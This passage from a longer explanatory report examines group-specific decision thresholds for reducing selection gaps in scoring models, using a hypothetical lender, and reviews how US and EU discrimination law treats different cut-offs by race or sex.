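This is the same as a threshold of θ for the favoured group and 1 − θ for the deprived group. With θ = 0.6, the rule implicitly weights wrongly refusing a qualified member of the deprived group 1.5 times as heavily as wrongly accepting an unqualified one. For the favoured group, the weights are the other way round.

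θ moves both thresholds by the same distance, so it can't also keep the number of people selected constant. With a common threshold of 0.50, the invented lender would have approved 520 people from A and 400 from B. A band from 0.46 to 0.54 would equalize them at 472 each, but would raise the total from 920 to 944. A band from 0.45 to 0.55 would reverse the gap, with 460 approved from A and 490 from B. The band in the textbook example also reversed the gap, whereas one from 0.34 to 0.66 would have left citizens 17 points ahead.

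Kamiran and colleagues recommend choosing θ on a validation dataset. They compared the best accuracy that three versions of their approach and earlier corrections achieved with a remaining gap of 5 points. Their approach was slightly more accurate on the Adult income data (84.8% against 84.5%) and Dutch census data (79.2% against 78.1%), and much more accurate on data about crime in US communities (77% against 67%).

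Like Žliobaitė and colleagues, they warn against closing a gap that has a legitimate explanation. They present their own method as safer because widening the band removes the unexplained part of the gap before the explained part. But a band wide enough to close the whole gap also removes the explained part. In the university example, where 12 of the gap's 22 points were explained, the correction should stop when 12 points remain.

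The method also cannot correct a reversal if the software still favours the group that was originally behind. The *fairnessThresholder* function in MathWorks' MATLAB searches for a band that brings the gap within set limits, by default 5 points either way for differences in selection rates. It always favours groups other than the reference group, which is the most common group in the data unless the user chooses another. If the other group is already too far ahead, widening the band increases the gap, so no setting works and the function leaves the threshold empty. It does the same when the original predictions already meet the limits, so a user could mistake a reversal the function cannot correct for a model that needs no correction.

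The documentation includes an example of a reversal that isn't worth correcting. On the Adult data, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.74 before the adjustment. It rose to 0.97 on the records used to choose the band and 1.005 on separate test records. Women were slightly ahead on the test records, but the ratio was far inside the default limits of 0.8 to 1.25.

### Confirming the new thresholds

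In the last step, the lender confirms the repair, which requires evidence that the gap is inside the tolerance band. Failing to find a new reversal isn't enough, because declaring a reversal requires evidence that the gap is outside the band. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends an *equivalence test*, which a model passes only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within the band. For a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model, the test uses a 90% interval.

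This takes a lot of data. If both groups really have a selection rate of 44.5%, the lender needs about 4,700 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 3 points, or about 1,700 from each with a tolerance of 5 points. A small lender may have to treat its new thresholds as provisional for several years, or choose a wider tolerance before it sees the results.

### Corrections that swing back and forth

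Repeated corrections can make the gap oscillate. Suppose one team at the lender raises B's threshold to match A's current selection rate of 40%, while another lowers A's threshold to match B's current rate of 49%. Both teams calculate correctly, but the lender ends up selecting 49% of A and 40% of B. The gap has moved from −9 points to +9, and if the teams do the same thing next quarter, it will return to −9.

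More generally, if each correction removes k times the current gap, then

new gap = (1 − k) × old gap

If k = 1, the gap disappears at once. If k is between 1 and 2, the gap changes sign with each correction but shrinks, so with k = 1.5 the lender's gap would go from −9 to +4.5 to −2.25. At k = 2 it alternates forever, as it does with the two teams, and above 2 it grows. Calculating the thresholds together avoids the teams' mistake, but a lender can also remove the same gap twice if it makes another correction before the effect of the last one shows up in its data. This is a particular risk with true positive rates, because repayment takes time.

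*Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) shows the same trade-off in advertising, where software adjusts bids to spend a budget evenly. An oversensitive controller swung between spending too quickly and too slowly. Smaller steps prevented the overshoot but took longer to reach the right level. If the lender took smaller steps, one group would remain at a disadvantage for longer.

*Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (Du, 2025) tests another method in simulations where each round of decisions changes who applies next. The method records how far the gap has exceeded the limit under each possible threshold, adds a margin for uncertainty, and gives priority to thresholds that still meet the limit. In a simulation based on COMPAS data with a limit of 3 points, the average gap was 1.0 point, compared with 4.0 for a method that adjusts a penalty whenever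 the gap exceeds the limit.

This is weak evidence of what would work for a lender recovering from a reversal. The simulations used one threshold for both groups and measured only the size of the gap, not which group it favored. The best permitted thresholds also accepted more than 98% of people, so the gap could hardly be large. A lender that approves fewer than half of its applicants may not get the same result.

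### The people who lose a place

A strong objection to raising A's threshold is that identifiable people lose loans they would otherwise have got. With 650 loans, these are the 70 applicants in A who score between 0.60 and 0.65. They would have got a loan under both the original common threshold and the thresholds that caused the reversal. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) makes the general point that any reordering in favour of one group may discriminate against individuals in another. The law may also restrict or prohibit raising a group's threshold.

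When places are scarce, leaving A's threshold alone also harms applicants in B. If A keeps 400 of the 650 loans, only 250 remain for B, and the lender is back to its original 15-point gap. A further reply, from *Case Study*, is that whenever an organisation chooses a fairer model over a more accurate one, some people who would have qualified under the more accurate model miss out, and separate thresholds only make this visible. That is a good answer to someone who prefers another method of correction, but it doesn't show that the 70 applicants should miss out.

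The objection is much weaker when the total stays at 890. A's threshold then falls, 45 people in A gain a loan, and the 45 people in B who lose one had qualified only because the lender overshot.

Adjusting both thresholds sometimes harms people without clearly helping anyone. When Wang and colleagues applied group thresholds to models of opioid treatment, the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients fell to about 3 percentage points or less in three of the four models. Part of the improvement came from making more errors about White patients, and in some cases the error rate rose for both groups. An organisation can rule out such adjustments by limiting how far either group's error rate may rise.

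Another version of reject-option classification is more selective about who loses an approval. Kamiran and colleagues compare each borderline person with the most similar people in the other group and give that person the decision most of them received. A borderline man would lose his approval only if the model had refused most of the women who resembled him. The organisation can give him this reason, although closing the same gap may require a wider band.

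Whichever method it uses, the lender can apply the new thresholds only to new applications, so nobody loses a loan they already have. If it can afford more loans and is willing to accept the extra defaults, it can also lower A's threshold instead of raising B's.

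## What US and EU law allows

The hypothetical lender can approve 40% of each group and still refuse an applicant from group A whose score would have been high enough in group B. US and EU discrimination law largely protects individuals, whichever group they belong to, so separate thresholds can be unlawful even if they don't reverse the gap between groups. A reversal isn't automatically unlawful, because either group may do better under a fair standard that applies to everyone.

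### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, prohibits employers from doing this to "any individual" (U.S. Code, *Title 42*). *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason, whether or not the employer intended it.

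Disparate impact goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black candidates at a higher rate, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

A claim of this kind now has three steps. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice that causes less disparity.

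As a rule of thumb for the first step, federal agencies have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. An employer whose applicants had the same scores as the invented lender's would, with a common threshold of 0.60, select group B at 62.5% of group A's rate. Lowering B's threshold to 0.50 would make the rates equal, but would expose the employer to a claim of disparate treatment, to which business necessity is no defence.

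Greater accuracy is therefore not much of a defence either. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) imagines a city that promotes firefighters to captain using a written exam and a field test. The city has evidence that the exam predicts success only for white candidates and the field test only for other candidates. Weighting the two parts differently for each group might identify better captains, but it would violate Title VII. An employer would face the same difficulty if its scores underrated one group and it used a lower cut-off for that group to correct them.

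### Test scores ranked within racial groups

Congress has already banned a practice very close to group thresholds. By the late 1980s, the most widely used employment test in the US was the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of twelve tests from the Department of Labor. The results determined which applicants were referred to many public and private employers. The department realised that ranking people by raw score would produce racial disparities and probably be unlawful under *Griggs*, so it converted each score into a percentile within the candidate's racial group. In Bent's example, a raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd.

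This is mathematically the same as setting group thresholds for demographic parity. If an office refers everyone above the 60th percentile of their own group, it selects 40% of every group, but the raw score needed differs between groups. For the invented lender's applicants, the required scores would be 0.60 for group A and 0.50 for group B.

The practice became one of the main disputes over the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and the final Act banned it in section 703(l) of Title VII (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)). An employer choosing whom to hire or promote may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for ..." because of a candidate's race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

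Courts have enforced this rule strictly for written tests. In 2001, a federal appeals court found that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score on a Chicago firefighters' exam would break the rule, as would equalizing the groups' averages. In 2006, another court held that Shreveport had used different cut-offs by separating exam scores by race and sex. Even a valid affirmative action plan would not have made this lawful.

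Physical fitness tests are an exception. Courts have accepted different standards for men and women, such as 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, because the two standards are equally demanding given average physical differences. An employer could try a similar argument for separate thresholds when a model's scores mean different things in different groups, but the firefighter example suggests that the argument would fail for race.

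### Three Supreme Court decisions

The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, then refused to use the results because white candidates had done better and it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

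If an employer scores this year's candidates, sees a 15-point gap and lowers group B's threshold before announcing the results, it would be in much the same position as New Haven. The gap alone wouldn't be strong enough evidence of disparate-impact liability, because an employer with a gap can still win if its model is job related. Changing a model for future candidates is less risky, since nobody has yet earned a place under the old rule.

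*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) held that race-conscious admissions at two universities were unconstitutional. A university that set a lower admission threshold for one racial group would very probably lose a similar case. The decision concerned higher education, but according to HR Dive (2026), lawyers expected it to discourage similar policies in the workplace.

The constitutional rule also applies to some private organisations. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits programmes that receive federal money from using racial classifications that would be unconstitutional for a government. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, restates this standard. A private hospital with federal funding should therefore be very cautious about setting different thresholds by race, even to offer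 extra help. Courts apply a somewhat less demanding test when a government treats men and women differently.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had favoured gay colleagues. Some lower courts had required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement, so a white or male applicant who challenges a group threshold has to prove no more than a Black or female applicant would. The ruling made such thresholds easier to challenge, but it didn't decide whether any particular threshold rule is lawful.

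### Federal policy in late 2026

US federal agencies have turned against disparate impact claims. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aims to eliminate them "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has decided to stop investigating such claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

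In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pushed employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job related, and only irrational or arbitrary practices can create liability. Under that standard, a hiring model that predicted performance even modestly well would probably not create liability.

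The EEOC (2026) voted later that month to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. It quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Ames* that Title VII gives the "same protections for every 'individual'". It also plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reports that the agency's timetable projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

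Title VII remains in force. CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* explains that the Justice Department's opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. Workers can still sue over disparate impact under federal law and some state laws. For now, an employer that uses group-specific thresholds is much more likely to attract a federal investigation than one with an unexplained gap between groups.

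Section 703(l) bans different cut-offs only in employment, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex. The executive order applies to "all contexts", including lending. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under that Act, so a lender should check which version is in force. Home loans are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 2015.

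### Can group thresholds be lawful affirmative action?

Bent argues from the wording of section 703(l) that employers have room to use race when they design fair algorithms. Congress banned different cut-offs for "employment related tests", although elsewhere in Title VII it used the much broader term "employment practice". The lawmakers who debated the ban were concerned with ability tests like the General Aptitude Test Battery. On this reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could interview white applicants with a school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75, because a grade average isn't an employment test. In Bent's view, a model that makes predictions from applicants' records isn't an employment test either.

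The employer would still need a valid plan. The Supreme Court approved voluntary plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). Under these cases, a plan must respond to a clear imbalance in the workforce, must not unnecessarily harm other workers' interests or bar them completely, and must aim to reach a balance rather than maintain one permanently. Bent thinks many fairness constraints could meet these conditions, because they treat race as one factor among many and an employer can remove them once they're no longer necessary.

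The law also has a practical reason to allow some use of race. Removing race from the data doesn't stop a model from discriminating, because postcodes, schools and career gaps can act as substitutes. An employer may need to know which groups people belong to in order to detect and correct this discrimination.

For explicit group thresholds, the opposing argument is stronger. If two applicants have the same score and the employer accepts one and rejects the other only because of their group, that is clearly disparate treatment, even if the motive is good. Title VII prohibits employment practices in which race or sex is even one motivating factor.

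A hiring model also works much like a test. It uses information about a candidate to produce a score that predicts performance, and the employer chooses a cut-off. The Department of Labor defended its aptitude test as a predictor of performance too. It would be odd if Congress had banned different cut-offs on a twelve-part exam but allowed them on a model that uses the same answers. Bent's reading is more plausible for a model that uses only career records, but the general ban on disparate treatment still applies to such a model.

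Bent's case has also become weaker since 2020. It relied partly on affirmative action guidelines that the EEOC has rescinded. *Weber* and *Johnson* remain good law, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes, but a plan's defenders have less official support. For public employers, Bent also drew on earlier decisions that allowed universities to consider race as part of a flexible review, and the Harvard decision has largely removed that support. Even in 2020, Bent thought a demographic parity requirement was the fairness constraint most open to constitutional challenge, because a court could easily see it as a quota.

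### Choosing a different model beforehand

An employer can often narrow a gap in selection rates without using anyone's group when it decides. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and the employer's current model selects 40% of A and 25% of B at a common threshold. A second model predicts performance equally well but selects 36% of A and 29% of B. The total is still 650, but B's rate is now about 81% of A's, just above four-fifths. Everyone faces the same threshold, so no rejected applicant can point to someone in the other group who was selected with the same score.

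This is much easier to defend than a group threshold. Under the third step of a disparate impact claim, an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact, so adopting one voluntarily should normally be lawful. Legal scholars disagree about corrections made after the employer has seen the results. According to Bent, Kroll and colleagues think that *Ricci* may create difficulties for such corrections, whereas Pauline Kim argues that it doesn't prohibit an employer from revising an algorithm after discovering a discriminatory effect.

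Bent suggests going further and designing neutral rules to reduce racial gaps. Texas, for example, admits students in the top ten per cent of their high school class to its state university. This works like the aptitude test's percentiles, except that Texas ranks students within schools instead of within races. The state adopted the plan to improve racial balance, but the Supreme Court did not subject it to the strict test for racial classifications.

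The Office of Legal Counsel is much stricter. It treats even neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance, and considers the victims to be the members of the group who are "balanced down". In the example, these would be the A applicants who lost places when A's rate fell from 40% to 36%. That position is hard to reconcile with a statute that penalises employers for refusing less discriminatory alternatives. To be safe under either view, an employer should choose the new model for reasons that don't depend on its effect on the groups, such as better prediction or the removal of an irrelevant input.

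Another neutral option is to lower the threshold for everyone. At a threshold of 0.45, the employer would select 58% of A and 49% of B, and the ratio would rise to 84%. But the employer would have to select 1,070 people instead of 650, so this only works when there are enough places.

Methods that use group membership during training but not when making decisions fall in between. They apply one threshold to everybody, but their designers have used group membership to shape the scores. Lipton and colleagues showed that these methods can also take places from members of the group they are supposed to help. Whether a court would treat them as racial classifications is unsettled, and the answer may depend on the method.

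### Positive action in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes *direct discrimination*, which roughly corresponds to disparate treatment, from *indirect discrimination*, which roughly corresponds to disparate impact. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that a rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law also allows *positive action*, meaning measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a characteristic such as sex. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as an exception to equal treatment and interprets it narrowly.

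*The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Poe and El Mestari, 2024) sets out the main cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), two equally qualified people sought a promotion in the Bremen parks department. A local law automatically gave priority to the woman because women were underrepresented. The Court rejected the law because it gave women absolute and unconditional priority, and so replaced equal opportunity with equal results.

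In *Marschall* (1997), a German state also preferred equally qualified women, but made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate outweighed that preference. The Court accepted this rule, provided that every candidate received an objective individual assessment. It recognised that stereotypes often lead employers to promote a man over an equally qualified woman, so equal qualifications don't guarantee equal chances.

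*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a professorship at the University of Gothenburg. The selection board had ranked a man above a woman, but the university appointed the woman under a Swedish rule that favoured sufficiently qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex. The Court held that EU law did not allow such a preference, even if the difference in merit was small or the preference was limited to a fixed number of posts.

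The Court was more flexible about earlier stages of a career. In *Badeck* (2000), it allowed employers to reserve training places for women and to guarantee interviews to women who met all the conditions for a job, in fields where women were underrepresented.

If B is the underrepresented sex and the scores measure merit, these decisions would probably apply to a hiring model as follows:

| Rule | Closest case | Likely result |
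|---|---|---|
| B always wins a tie | *Kalanke* | Unlawful |
| B wins a tie unless an individual assessment favours the A candidate | *Marschall* | Lawful |
| B needs a lower score than A to get the job | *Abrahamsson* | Unlawful |
| Every B candidate who meets the job's requirements gets an interview | *Badeck* | Lawful |

A tie-break can't close much of a gap. Suppose an employer with the invented lender's scores has 637 jobs and treats scores from 0.60 to 0.61 as equal. About 14 people from A and 12 from B would compete for the last 13 jobs. Choosing by lot would leave a gap of about 14.9 points, while always preferring B would leave 13.7. The *Marschall* exception would usually leave the gap slightly above 13.7.

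These cases all concerned sex and employment. Poe and El Mestari acknowledge that scholars disagree about how far the same limits apply to other characteristics. The cases also don't settle how an EU court would treat a lender's thresholds, although EU directives also require equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services.

### Do fairness corrections in hiring break EU law?

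Poe and El Mestari argue that many automated hiring systems probably cross these limits. They mainly object to corrections that force selection rates closer together when the groups differ in qualifications. Such corrections have to overvalue some people's qualifications and undervalue others'. They are also applied automatically, without anyone checking whether a particular candidate deserves an exception, so they lack the safeguard that made the rule in *Marschall* lawful. Poe and El Mestari conclude that these corrections resemble the preference in *Abrahamsson*. They cite earlier research that found several commercial systems for preselecting candidates apply such corrections, often using the four-fifths rule.

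They also reject setting a minimum competence score and then equalizing selection rates among everyone above it. The preferred candidates would all be qualified, but some would still be chosen over better-qualified candidates from the other group.

A good objection is that this argument relies too heavily on the scores. Poe and El Mestari treat a model's accuracy on representative data as objective assessment, but a model can accurately predict the opinions of biased managers. If past managers recorded one in five qualified women as unqualified, a lower threshold for women might restore a common standard. The court in *Marschall* recognised that stereotypes distort promotions. Wachter and colleagues have argued that EU law aims at real equality, and that fairness measures which treat past outcomes as correct can perpetuate old inequalities.

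This reply justifies correcting an error that the employer can demonstrate, but not adopting parity as a general target, because biased records may account for only part of the gap. Where possible, the employer should correct the records and retrain the model. Doing so would also help the employer show that it assessed each candidate objectively.

Many of these systems select candidates for interviews rather than for jobs. *Badeck* gives an employer more freedom at that stage, as long as the women it invites meet all the job's requirements. Poe and El Mestari's argument is therefore most persuasive for automatic thresholds that determine who is hired, and less so for shortlists.

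### The effect on moving one threshold or both

The hypothetical lender can estimate its legal exposure by counting the applicants in group A whom it refuses even though their scores would be high enough for approval in group B. The table shows this count for the reversal in which B's threshold had fallen to 0.45, and for the possible repairs.

| Rule | A's threshold | B's threshold | Total loans | Refused in A with a score that passes in B | Refused in A, but approved under a common 0.60 |
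|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 890 | 180 | 0 |
| Raise B's threshold | 0.60 | 0.50 | 800 | 120 | 0 |
| Move both and keep 890 loans | 0.5625 | 0.475 | 890 | 105 | 0 |
| Move both and make 650 loans | 0.65 | 0.55 | 650 | 130 | 70 |
| Common threshold | 0.60 | 0.60 | 650 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering only B's threshold is easier to defend politically, because nobody in A loses a loan they would have got before, but it is still different treatment under the law. Each of the 120 people in the second row can point to successful B applicants with the same score, although they may find it harder to prove a loss.

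Keeping 890 loans moves both thresholds but can be less risky than raising B's threshold alone, because the two thresholds end up closer together and fewer people are left in this position. The riskiest option is to raise A's threshold above its original level, because the 70 applicants it rejects can show that they would have got loans under the old common rule and lost them because of their group.

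People in B have the same rights. If the lender raises B's threshold because too many of them are getting loans, the applicants who lose out can also claim that it acted because of their group. Returning to a common threshold is the easiest repair to defend, even though it brings back the 15-point gap. The lender can then check for bad records and irrelevant inputs, or look for a better model. Its case for separate thresholds is weakest when a legitimate factor explains the gap, because there is no error to correct.

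An organisation can still measure its gaps, subject to privacy law. In a 2007 case on school admissions, Justice Kennedy listed tracking performance and other statistics by race among the steps unlikely to raise constitutional problems. Poe and El Mestari also accept measurement, since it doesn't change any decision by itself. The lender can therefore keep monitoring the signed gap even where it can't lawfully use group thresholds to close it.
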